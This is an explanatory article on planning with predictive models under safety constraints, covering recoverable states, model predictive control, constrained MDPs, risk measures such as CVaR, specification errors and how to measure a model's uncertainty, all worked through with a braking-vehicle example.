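# Planning with predictive models under safety constraints

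## What the planner is given and what it must produce

A planner with a predictive model chooses actions by first working out what they would lead to. It is given a model of how some part of the world responds to an agent's actions, and a description of the conditions the agent should reach and those it must avoid. From these, it determines what the agent should do. Refineries have used this principle since the 1970s, and robots, driverless cars and some software agents now use versions of it. Safety is a constraint on the search, so the planner rejects any course of action that ends in a forbidden condition, however well it does on everything else.

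### The basic terms

A vehicle that is driving straight at a wall and cannot steer illustrates most of the vocabulary. It travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second (5 m/s²). This limit is realistic for a hard stop. UNECE's *UN R152* (2026), a proposal to amend the United Nations rules on automatic emergency braking, puts emergency braking demand at 5.0 m/s² or more.

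The *state* is the information about the present needed to predict what comes next. For this vehicle, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are enough. World Labs' essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) describes the state as an underlying reality that no agent sees directly. An agent receives *observations*, such as a camera frame or a radar reading, and in practice has to estimate d and v from them. An *action* is what the agent can choose at each step, here a braking level b from 0 to 5 m/s².

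A *predictive model*, or *world model*, gives the next state from the present state and an action. For a time step of length Δ, the vehicle's model has two lines, which hold until it comes to rest:

d′ = d − vΔ + ½bΔ²

v′ = v − bΔ

This model gives a single next state. If the road may be wet, a better model gives several possible next states with their probabilities. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case for models that learn from data. A network condenses the history of observations and actions into a *latent state*, a compact internal description. For each action the planner considers, the model then gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, the next observation, the reward and any safety cost. The latent state need not match the physical one. This matters for safety because two histories can be equivalent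 for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to pick the safe action.

The term "world model" also covers products that would be little use to a planner. World Labs describes a video generator whose city looks flawless from a drone but becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

The designer also specifies two sets of states. The *target set* contains the states the planner should reach or remain in, for instance standing still between 1 and 3 m from the wall. The *failure set* contains the states it must never enter, here contact with the wall while the vehicle is moving. The task of reaching the target set without entering the failure set is a *reach-avoid problem*. The *horizon* is the number of future steps the planner considers, so a horizon of 30 steps of 0.1 s each covers 3 s.

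Control engineers usually add a cost. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which the planner must find the inputs that minimise a running cost over time plus a cost on the final state, while the system obeys its dynamics and both inputs and states stay within their permitted sets. A solution may not exist. When one does, it often lies at the edge of what the constraints permit. In the book's example of a racing car that must stay on the track, the fastest lap uses full throttle and steering at the physical limit. It therefore matters a good deal where the designer sets the constraints.

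### A collision that has not happened yet

Braking to a stop from speed v at constant deceleration b takes v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres. With v = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s², that is 2 s and 10 m.

At 9 m from the wall, the vehicle has not touched anything, so it is outside the failure set. But even with full braking, it hits the wall after about 1.4 s at 3.2 m/s, and with gentler braking it hits sooner and faster. The state is therefore *unrecoverable*. A *recoverable* state is one from which at least one way of acting still avoids the failure set. For this vehicle, the recoverable states are those where d is at least v²/10.

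Roboticists call the vehicle's predicament an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines this as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition includes the motion of obstacles as well as the robot's own, so a parked car can be in such a state if a truck is sliding towards it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly distinguishes safety violations from the "irrecoverable" states that lead to them.

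The designer chooses the failure set, but the dynamics alone then determine which other states are unrecoverable, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out. Any change in the dynamics moves the boundary of these states. With brakes that manage 8 m/s², the vehicle stops in 6.25 m and can still avoid failure from 9 m away, but on ice, at 2 m/s², it needs 25 m. Speed matters more because stopping distance grows with its square, so at 20 m/s the original brakes need 40 m. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* describes this quadratic growth and adds that for "driftless" systems, which stay put when nothing drives them, the region is no larger than the obstacle itself. Other systems can reach states where they have not yet failed but are bound to, because momentum or something else carries them on after the agent has changed course.

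Such states occur in ordinary testing. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark of whether driving models react to objects inserted into their path, looked for collisions that no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the vehicle's recorded path could prevent. At a look-ahead of half a second, these made up 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in the other. At longer look-aheads there were none. The criterion ignores swerving, so a few of these collisions may have been avoidable. In the rest, the driving model would have failed the test however it braked in that last half second.

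How far ahead a planner must look depends on how long an unrecoverable state can take to end in failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that every such state does so within some fixed number of steps. A planner with a longer horizon than that needs no separate list of unrecoverable states, because every plan it tries from one of them ends in a crash within the horizon. For the vehicle, at speeds up to 10 m/s, a horizon of a little over 2 s is enough, but 1 s is too short. At 10 m/s and 10.5 m from the wall, a planner with a 1 s horizon finds that the vehicle can hold its speed for the whole second without touching the wall. After a tenth of a second at that speed, the vehicle is 9.5 m away and can no longer avoid a crash. The assumption is reasonable for a car but much less so for an aircraft with too little fuel to reach any runway, since it may fly normally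 for hours.

When the model is uncertain, the planner can only judge a state to be recoverable with some probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tests whether a particular *backup policy*, whose only task is to avoid failure, would with high probability return the system to a *control-invariant set* within a set number of steps. A control-invariant set is a set of states that some policy can keep the system inside forever. The test can reject states from which a different policy would have recovered, and it may reject more of them if the backup policy has fewer steps.

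A state can also be recoverable without leading to the goal. The same textbook section describes a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot back out. The car can avoid a collision for ever by standing still, but it can never get anywhere else. The planner therefore has to consider the failure set and the target set together.

### Plans and policies

A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, while a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Gammelli and colleagues note that the best plan and the best policy produce identical behaviour if the model is exact, the agent knows the state perfectly, and nothing disturbs the system. Their behaviour differs once something unexpected happens.

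Suppose the vehicle starts 21 m from the wall at 10 m/s and should stop 1 m short of it. Braking at 2.5 m/s² for 4 s takes exactly 20 m, so this plan is correct on a flat road. If the road instead slopes downhill by about 5% and the model omits the slope, every braking command produces 0.5 m/s² less deceleration than the model predicts. If the vehicle follows the plan unchanged, it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

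A policy can do better with the same faulty model. Suppose it brakes at v²/(2(d − 1)), the level that would stop the vehicle at the 1 m mark if the model were right. On the slope, the speed falls too slowly for the distance left, so the formula gives a higher value with each new measurement, rising to about 2.85 m/s² at the halfway point and reaching the full 5 m/s² only in about the last 15 cm. The vehicle stops almost on the mark. The rule has no term for the slope, so the correction comes entirely from measuring speed and distance again.

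Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot on a grid. When a gust of wind pushes the robot up a row, the remaining moves of its fixed sequence miss the goal, but a policy has an action for the new row. A policy for every state takes more computing than a single sequence, so a common compromise is to compute one reference trajectory and add a simple feedback rule that steers the system back towards it.

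Feedback helps only while the state is recoverable. If the vehicle holds its speed until it is 10 m from the wall and its brakes then turn out to give only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and will hit the wall under any braking rule.

### Three ways to get behaviour from a model

One option is to compute a complete policy in advance. An algorithm finds and stores the best action for every state on a grid, and the running system looks it up. This is easy for the vehicle, because distances up to 50 m in steps of 10 cm and speeds up to 10 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s make a table of about 50,000 entries. Adding sideways position and heading, with 100 values each, increases the table to more than 500 million entries.

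Replanning at every step avoids the need for the table. The planner plans only from the vehicle's current state. It compares candidate braking sequences over the horizon, executes the first action of the best one, and starts again from the next observation. This is *model predictive control* (MPC). The resulting series of plans behaves like a policy because each new plan begins from what actually happened. The calculation has to finish in time, however, because a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 2 m during a 0.2 s delay.

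The model can also generate trajectories for training a policy, usually a neural network, which then picks actions quickly without any search. Wang and colleagues observe that such a policy may never use the model after training, yet can retain the model's biases. For example, if the model overestimates how well a car brakes, the policy learns to brake late, and it does no new planning on the road that could correct the error.

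Designers combine these methods. For example, TD-MPC, a learned controller, plans over a short horizon and uses a learned value estimate beyond that. Wang and colleagues also list using a model only to evaluate a policy produced elsewhere. How far that evaluation can be trusted depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system being tested.

### How the methods developed

Industry adopted predictive control because it needed to handle constraints. The optimal control theory of the early 1960s generally did not deal with limits on inputs and outputs, and *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) lists this among the reasons it had little effect on the process industries. A plant often makes the most money at the point where several limits meet, so its controller has to keep it close to those limits without crossing them. Propoi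 in 1963 and Lee and Markus in 1967 had already described the remedy, which was to optimise the inputs over a future period, apply the first part of the result and repeat. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, set out his own version in a 1969 thesis proposal, which required the algorithm to respect the limited range of valves and compressors and to correct its predictions by feedback. He got to try it in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months, according to *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025). Jacques Richalet developed a similar package, IDCOM, in France the same year. Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, thinks it unlikely that either man knew of the other's work before 1979. Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 applications reported by vendors by 1999, and refining accounted for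 67% of those they could classify. The method has since spread to power systems, robotics and aerospace, according to *Teaching model predictive control*.

Operations research and computer science developed their own approaches to planning. The Markov decision process, from the 1950s, describes sequential choice when actions have uncertain results. Automated planning programs such as STRIPS, from around 1970, searched for sequences of symbolic actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. World Labs traces the phrase "world model" back to 1943, when Kenneth Craik suggested that people think by trying out events on a miniature copy of the world in their heads. It dates the phrase's arrival in neural networks to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Between 2018 and 2023, learned models became good enough to plan with from camera images. PlaNet searched for actions inside a learned latent state,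 Dreamer trained policies on imagined trajectories, MuZero showed that a useful model need not reproduce observations, and TD-MPC2 handled many continuous control tasks with one model. Newer systems generate interactive video worlds or predict a robot's actions and their results together, but World Labs judged in June 2026 that almost all robot demonstrations of planners still came from heavily constrained laboratory set-ups. Wang and colleagues add that this history does not by itself show that safety has improved.

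### The order of work

Someone who wants to build a planner of this kind works in roughly the following order, shown here for the vehicle.

1. Specify the target set, the failure set and the limits on actions: stop 1 to 3 m from the wall, never touch it while moving, brake at no more than 5 m/s².
2. Build the model and measure how far its predictions miss.
3. Find the recoverable states, which here are those with d of at least v²/10.
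4. Compute the behaviour, whether as a stored policy, by replanning or by training.
5. Add margins for model error. If the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², reserve 12.5 m for the stop from 10 m/s.
6. Put a *safety filter* between the planner and the brakes, a separate check that replaces any command that would take the vehicle out of the recoverable states.
7. Test the whole system, including on roads that the model does not describe well.

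After testing, the designer often has to revise earlier items on the list. If a trial on a wet road shows that the brakes provide only 3 m/s² of deceleration, stopping from 10 m/s takes nearly 17 m, and the designer has to change the model, the recoverable states, the policy and the filter.

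## Writing down the goal and the forbidden states

On a dry road with reliable brakes, the designer can write the vehicle's task in one line as "stop 1 to 3 m from the wall and never touch it while moving". If the brakes fail on one stop in a million, no policy that drives towards the wall can guarantee this. The designer then has to decide how much risk to accept and how the planner should weigh that risk against reaching the goal.

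The table gives the usual ways of combining a goal with a prohibition. The state is s, the reward at each step is r (a number measuring progress on the task), and the safety cost is c, which might be 1 when the vehicle hits the wall and 0 otherwise. Σ is the sum of r or c over a run, E is the average over the runs a policy can produce, P is a probability, F is the failure set, and T is the target set.

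| Form | Problem for the planner |
|---|---|
| Penalty | maximise E[Σr − λΣc] |
| Hard constraint | maximise E[Σr] while s stays outside F in every possible run |
| Budget on expected cost | maximise E[Σr] while E[Σc] ≤ d |
| Chance constraint per step | maximise E[Σr] while P(s in F) ≤ δ at each step |
| Chance constraint over the run | maximise E[Σr] while P(s in F at any step) ≤ δ |
| Limit on conditional value at risk | maximise E[Σr] while Σc averages at most d over the worst fraction α of runs |
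| Reach-avoid probability | minimise expected running cost while P(s reaches T without entering F) ≥ p |
| Temporal-logic formula φ | maximise E[Σr] while P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ p |

### Penalties and budgets

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take one of two routes. The short one is worth 10 on average but ends in failure 5% of the time. The long one is worth 6 and never fails. The designer will accept failure on at most 1% of trips.

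With a penalty of λ for each failure, the short route is worth 10 − 0.05λ. That is more than the long route's 6 when λ is below 80, so the planner always takes the short route and breaks the limit. Above 80, it always takes the long route. At exactly 80, the two routes and every mixture of them have the same score.

A budget on expected safety cost turns the task into a *constrained Markov decision process* (constrained MDP), where the goal is to maximise expected reward within that budget. If the vehicle takes the short route on a share q of trips, its average value is 6 + 4q and its failure rate is 0.05q. The 1% budget allows q up to 0.2, so the best policy within it takes the short route at random with probability 0.2 and has an average value of 6.8.

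Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from ordinary optimisation that jumps in the same way. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but if a fixed penalty on sin x replaces the constraint, the minimum is always at 0 or π/2. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task where no weighted sum of the rewards can produce the optimal policy.

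A heavy enough penalty does at least keep the planner within the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves this for penalties on runs whose accumulated cost exceeds the limit. In the two-route case, any penalty above 80 is enough, but it lowers value by 0.8 per trip.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between safety and the objective, but the resulting level of safety has to be found by trial. In one of their examples, finding a coefficient that made half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven training runs. Lowering a coefficient can also look like routine tuning, whereas raising a budget from 1% to 2% clearly loosens the constraint. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no natural threshold, and a smooth ride is probably one.

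### The Lagrange multiplier

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. For the two routes, the planner chooses q to maximise

L(q, λ) = 6 + 4q − λ(0.05q − 0.01)

and after each round it updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (failure rate − 0.01))

where η is a step size, say 100. Starting from λ = 0, the planner takes the short route. Its failure rate is 4 percentage points over budget, so λ rises by 4 per round and reaches 80 after twenty rounds. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of the short route, λ goes to 84. The planner then switches to the long route, which is 1 point under budget, and λ takes four rounds to fall back to 80. From then on the vehicle takes the short route once in every five rounds, which is the right proportion.

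Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of this cycling by treating the multiplier as part of the state and updating it while the agent acts. They prove that the resulting actions are samples from the optimal policy. Cycling is a problem when the result has to be a single trained network, so Ramirez and colleagues damp the updates where necessary. They compared fixed penalties with multiplier updates on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for the multiplier. For small constrained MDPs, linear programming finds the optimal policy directly.

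The multiplier's final value here is 80, which means that each extra percentage point of budget is worth 0.8. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution satisfies the constraint.

It is less clear that a planner should randomise when failure is grave. The argument for randomising is that the mixture meets the designer's limit on the overall failure rate. Over 1,000 trips, the vehicle takes the short route about 200 times, fails about 10 times and earns 800 more than on the long route alone. But a passenger on one of those 200 trips faces a 5% risk, five times the limit, even though a safe route was available.

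The mixture also fits no consistent view of how bad a failure is. Moving one trip from the long route to the short one gains 4 and adds 0.05 failures, or 80 per failure. A designer who thinks a failure is worse than losing 80 should never want the short route, and one who thinks it is less bad should always want it. Mixing is best only because the limit came from elsewhere, such as a regulator or a contract. Mixing seems fine for late deliveries or battery wear, but hard to defend for deaths. A designer can rule it out by applying the 1% limit to each trip after the choice of route, which leaves only the long one.

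### Limits on every run, or on nearly every run

Under a hard constraint, a planner may not accept a violation for any amount of reward. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, consider worst-case planning suitable when the designer knows the bounds on disturbances, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They say it has been very successful in aerospace. Without such bounds, worst-case planning can rule out every useful plan. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would stay in its garage.

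Some hard limits apply to a running total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. Limiting average energy use would not enforce this, because a car that has charge to spare on average may still run out on many trips. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method of adding the remaining budget to the state. The rule then becomes a check at each step that the car uses no more energy than it has left.

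A *chance constraint* requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in operations research in 1959. Robot planners use it for events that either happen or do not, such as collisions. A later section shows how to convert it into a distance to keep from the wall.

Whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole run makes a large difference. With a 1% limit at each of 30 steps, a run can fail 26% of the time if the steps are independent, and up to 30% of the time in the worst case. To keep the whole run within 1%, the designer can divide the limit by 30 and allow about 0.03% per step. This is safe because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But dividing the limit this way can be very cautious. If one run in 100 goes wrong and spends 20 steps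 in the failure set, the per-step probabilities add up to 20%, although only 1% of runs fail.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a limit on the probability of a collision during a run is not equivalent to a budget on expected cumulative cost. The two match if the cost is 1 at the first failure and the run then ends, as in the two-route example, but not if cost keeps accumulating after a failure or the formula discounts the future. With the common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 200 counts only 0.13 times as much as a crash at the start, so a planner could meet a discounted budget by crashing late.

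Wachi and colleagues sort these constraints by whether they limit an average or must hold with certainty. The second kind usually gives more safety and less reward. Algorithms for expected-cost budgets typically meet them only after training has finished, while those for limits on every step usually aim to respect them during training too.

### Counting how bad the worst outcomes are

A chance constraint doesn't distinguish mild failures from severe ones, and an average can hide the severe ones. Suppose a policy produces costs of 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. Its mean cost is 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.4, the same as for a policy that always costs 1.4. But the worst 5% of runs, the only ones with any cost, have a mean cost of 1.4/0.05 = 28.

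This last figure is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 5% level, the mean cost in the worst 5% of cases. *Value at risk* is the threshold where those worst cases begin, and here it is 0, because 95% of runs cost nothing. If the rare cost of 100 were 10,000, value at risk would still be 0, and so would the effect on a rule that only 5% of runs may cost anything. CVaR would rise to 2,008. Its general definition, for a cost Z and a fraction α, is

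CVaR(Z) = the minimum over s of s + E[max(Z − s, 0)]/α

With s = 0 and α = 0.05, this again gives 28.

The main drawback of CVaR is computing time. The best action can depend on the costs so far as well as the current state, so the planning problem is much larger. In a simulated stormwater system, Wang and Chapman's code, which was not written for speed, took 136 hours on 30 processor cores to optimise CVaR, against 10 minutes for exponential utility, a risk measure for which the best action depends only on the current state.

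Majumdar and Pavone argue for CVaR and its relatives from axioms, most of which come from finance. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause, and treat the size of the deposit as the measure of risk. A sensible agency, they argue, would follow six rules:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
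- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
- Law invariance: robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

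The first four axioms define a *coherent* risk measure. Any such measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, so it gives some protection when the planner's probabilities are wrong.

Measures that break the rules can lead to bad choices. One popular measure adds the variance to the mean. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, yet it scores 3.75 against 3.44, so a robot using this measure picks the second. Value at risk can fail even more badly. At the 30% level, it ranks a controller with a 20% chance of a ten billion cost above one whose cost never exceeds 3, because the threshold is 1.99 for the first and 2 for the second.

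CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but so do the plain average and the worst case, so the axioms rule out some bad measures but don't determine how cautious a robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do these separately, so it is unclear what two separate deposits would mean. The deposit interpretation also requires assigning a monetary value to every outcome, including injuries.

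When decisions are made in sequence, a plan can also meet a risk limit from every possible next state but fail it from the start. Suppose a run leads with equal probability to state A or state B, and the designer requires the worst two-thirds of outcomes to have an average cost of at most 0. From A, the equally likely costs are 1, −1 and −1, where negative costs are gains. From B, they are 10, −10 and −10. The worst two-thirds average exactly 0 from either state, so both pass. But from the start, the worst four of the six outcomes are 10, 1, −1 and −1, which average 2.25, so the plan fails. Majumdar and Pavone describe a case of this kind and recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, using each result to calculate the one for the step before. That restores consistency, but the final number no longer has a simple meaning such as "the mean of the worst 5%". *Risk-Aware Robotics*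 (2024) likewise treats an ordinary coherent risk measure as describing only present conditions, which a dynamic version has to extend over time.

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) objects to positive homogeneity, arguing that limits with this property fail to restrain traders who seek extreme risks. A trade with a measured risk of zero or less stays within a limit of zero even when it is made a thousand times larger, however large its rare losses become. A robot can seldom scale up its risks this way, so the objection probably matters more for software that trades or spends money than for a vehicle.

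### Reaching the target and following an order

Under every form so far, a vehicle that never moves is perfectly safe, and only the reward favors moving. A *reach-avoid probability* covers both the goal and the forbidden states. It is the probability that a run reaches the target set without first entering the failure set. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse vehicle that must have at least a set probability of reaching a loading dock without hitting workers, while using as little battery as possible. From states where no policy can achieve that probability, the planner maximizes the probability of success instead of saving battery.

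A single success probability doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. With a success rate of 95%, the other 5% of runs could end in a collision or with the vehicle waiting in an aisle. If a collision is much worse than waiting, the designer should add a separate limit on collisions.

*Temporal logic* can express requirements about order and timing. Computer scientists proposed it for checking programs in the 1970s. It adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. The vehicle's task becomes

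□ ¬(touching the wall while moving) ∧ ◇□ (standing 1 to 3 m from the wall)

which means that it never hits the wall and eventually comes to rest in the right place for good. The examples in Wang and Chapman include a rule that a system entering one region must reach another within a minute with probability at least 0.95. A plain list of forbidden states cannot express this, since the same state may be fine after 50 seconds and a violation after 70. The planner has to add a clock to the state, and with many such rules the state can become very large.

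### When the specification is wrong

Each form in the table limits only the states and costs that someone has defined. The vehicle's failure set contains only contact with the wall. If a pedestrian stands 5 m from the wall, a plan that runs the pedestrian over and stops 2 m from the wall counts as a complete success. A better planner does not help and may make things worse, because a good optimiser will find the quickest way to the goal even if it passes through a hazard that nobody listed.

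A designer can guard against unforeseen hazards by listing the permitted states instead, so that every other state is forbidden. The vehicle will then be barred from driving in many harmless situations. Neither kind of list works if the state leaves out the hazard. If the state includes only distance and speed, for example, the designer cannot express that someone is standing in the road.

A proxy can be wrong even when the designer has thought of the right hazard. Wang and Chapman warn against managing floods by penalising the variance of the water level, because this penalises unusually low water as much as unusually high water. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes explicit constraints from implicit ones. A program can check an explicit constraint, such as "at least 1 m from the wall", with a formula. An implicit constraint, such as "not endangering anyone", needs a learned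 function to judge whether a state and action are acceptable. That function is also a proxy with errors of its own, including when designers train it on labelled images.

The threshold in a constraint can also be wrong. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) write in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that an agent that is still learning needs a cost threshold high enough to let it explore but low enough to make the final policy safe. Their planner avoids a fixed threshold by accepting only plans whose predicted cost is no higher than that of a separately trained safe policy. The limit therefore depends on how good that policy is.

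A goal and its constraints may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose the designer adds a comfort rule that the vehicle must never brake harder than 3 m/s². From 10 m/s, it needs 16.7 m to stop. If it is only 12 m from the wall at that speed, it cannot both obey the comfort rule and avoid the wall, so a planner that treats both as hard constraints finds no admissible plan. Designers usually fix this with a *slack variable*, which lets the planner exceed a constraint by some amount in return for a penalty. But if the designer gives slack to every constraint, the planner may violate even the important ones.

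Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, instead rank the constraints. Hard constraints must hold throughout, but the system may violate a soft one for up to a set total time. If that time is zero, the soft constraint becomes hard. One of their examples is a helicopter whose pilot may have to exceed the engine's torque limit briefly during a forced landing. They tested the method in simulation on an aircraft descending in wind after losing its engine. In the vehicle example, allowing one second of full braking at 5 m/s² cuts the stopping distance from 16.7 m to 11.7 m, so the vehicle can stop within 12 m while breaking the comfort rule only briefly.

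A *thresholded lexicographic* ordering extends this to any number of objectives. The planner first meets the threshold on the most important objective, then does as well as it can on the next without falling below that threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a driver crossing the country who must keep tolls within a budget and, subject to that, wants the most enjoyable roads. Without the threshold, the driver's first priority would be to minimise tolls, which would rule out a scenic route that cost even one cent more. Similarly, a vehicle whose first priority was to minimise the probability of a crash would stay parked.

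## Building the predictive model and measuring its error

Suppose the designer sets the planner to stop the vehicle 2 m from the wall, in the middle of the target set. If the predicted stopping distance is off by more than 1 m, the vehicle misses the target, and if the prediction is more than 2 m too short, the vehicle hits the wall. The designer therefore needs to know how wrong the predictions can be, which is much easier to work out for some kinds of model than for others.

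### Kinds of model

| Model | What it predicts | Data it needs | What the designer can say about its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations from physics | Next physical state | A few measurements to set the constants | A range of outcomes, from the range of the constants |
| Linear model fitted to data | Next physical state | Tens to thousands of recorded steps | Confidence intervals, if the system really is linear |
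| Gaussian process | Next physical state and a standard deviation | Usually up to a few thousand steps | An error band, if the assumed smoothness is right |
| Ensemble of neural networks | Several versions of the next state | Thousands of steps or more | How far the networks disagree |
| Recurrent state-space model | Next latent state, image and reward | Hours of images with actions | Only what separate tests show |
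| Latent model trained on reward | Next latent state, reward and future return | Many trials with rewards | Only what separate tests show |
| Joint-embedding model | Encoding of the next image | Hours of images with actions | Only what separate tests show |
| Video model | Next images | Large video collections, then recordings of the robot itself | Only what separate tests show |

Language models can also predict the results of actions, and a later section covers them.

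The equations for the vehicle come from physics, and the designer only has to measure the brakes. If tests give decelerations between 4 and 5 m/s², a stop from 10 m/s takes between 10 and 12.5 m. That range doesn't allow for anything the equations leave out, such as the slope in the earlier example.

With a fixed time step, the vehicle's two equations are linear in distance, speed and braking level. A designer who knew no physics could record some stops and find the coefficients by least squares. Standard statistics gives confidence intervals, but these are valid only if the true relation is linear. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so a model fitted between 5 and 10 m/s may be noticeably off at 30 m/s, and the intervals don't account for this error.

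A robot that works from camera images usually has no short list of physical variables, so it learns a latent state. The training determines what that state retains. Recurrent state-space models, such as those in PlaNet and Dreamer, combine a memory carried from step to step with a random part for what the memory cannot determine. They learn by reconstructing images and predicting rewards.

*TD-MPC2* (2023) does without the reconstruction. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for this family, the training loss combines three squared errors:

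(r̂ − r)² + (Q̂ − y)² + ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

Here r is the reward, Q̂ is the predicted future return, y is the estimate of that return used as a training target, and z′ is the encoding of the next observation. If an object affects neither reward nor return, the latent state can omit it without increasing the loss.

Joint-embedding models predict the encoding of the next image rather than the image itself. *DINO-WM* (2024) takes its encodings from DINO, a pretrained vision network. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final encoding is close to the goal image's encoding. Models that learn their own encoder need an extra loss term to keep the encodings spread out, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same encoding.

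Video models predict the images themselves, which people can then inspect.

### Randomness and lack of data

If the vehicle repeats the same stop 100 times, the stopping distances will differ a little because of gusts and bumps. This is randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data. A designer who has tested the brakes only at 10 m/s is unsure how they behave at 20 m/s, but can find out by testing them at that speed.

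A *Gaussian process* estimates the second kind from an assumption about smoothness: inputs that lie close together should give similar outputs. Suppose it models how far the real deceleration departs from the commanded one, and the designer has made one accurate measurement at 10 m/s. With a common choice of smoothness assumption, the standard deviation at speed x is

σ√(1 − exp(−(x − 10)²/ℓ²))

where σ is the typical size of the departure and ℓ is the speed difference over which it changes. For σ = 0.5 m/s² and ℓ = 3 m/s, the standard deviation is 0 at 10 m/s, 0.16 m/s² at 11 m/s and 0.5 m/s² at 20 m/s.

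The estimate is unreliable if ℓ is poorly chosen. If the designer sets ℓ to 30 m/s, the standard deviation at 20 m/s is also 0.16 m/s², although nobody has tested the brakes near that speed. Abrupt changes, such as a tyre starting to slide, violate the smoothness assumption. Exact Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points.

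An *ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different starting weights, often on different samples of the data. Suppose five networks predict decelerations of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 m/s², and each also predicts random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance from randomness is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance between the five predictions is 0.02, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty. The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends ensembles because a single network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, while the predictions of several networks often differ there.

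The five networks can agree and still be wrong. If they all learned from stops on dry roads and receive only speed and braking level as inputs, they will agree on the dry-road answer when the road is icy. A Gaussian process with the same inputs would make the same mistake.

Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers draw several samples from one model instead. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) treats these samples as an ensemble and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. This can confuse randomness in the outcome with error in the model. Samples from a perfect model of a coin toss will disagree, some giving heads and others tails, even though more training could not improve the model.

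Still, the spread between samples can be a useful warning. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model on most of a 427-hour data set covering 210 simulated tasks. They tested three warning signals: the variation between samples, the instability of the prediction while the model generates it, and the change in a predicted latent state when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the actual prediction error. The errors were concentrated where training data was sparse. When shown an unfamiliar maze, for instance, the model could place the ball and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Drawing training examples evenly across tasks, instead of in proportion to their recorded frames,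 reduced the errors. It is still an open question whether the signals work as well on real robots with noisy sensors.

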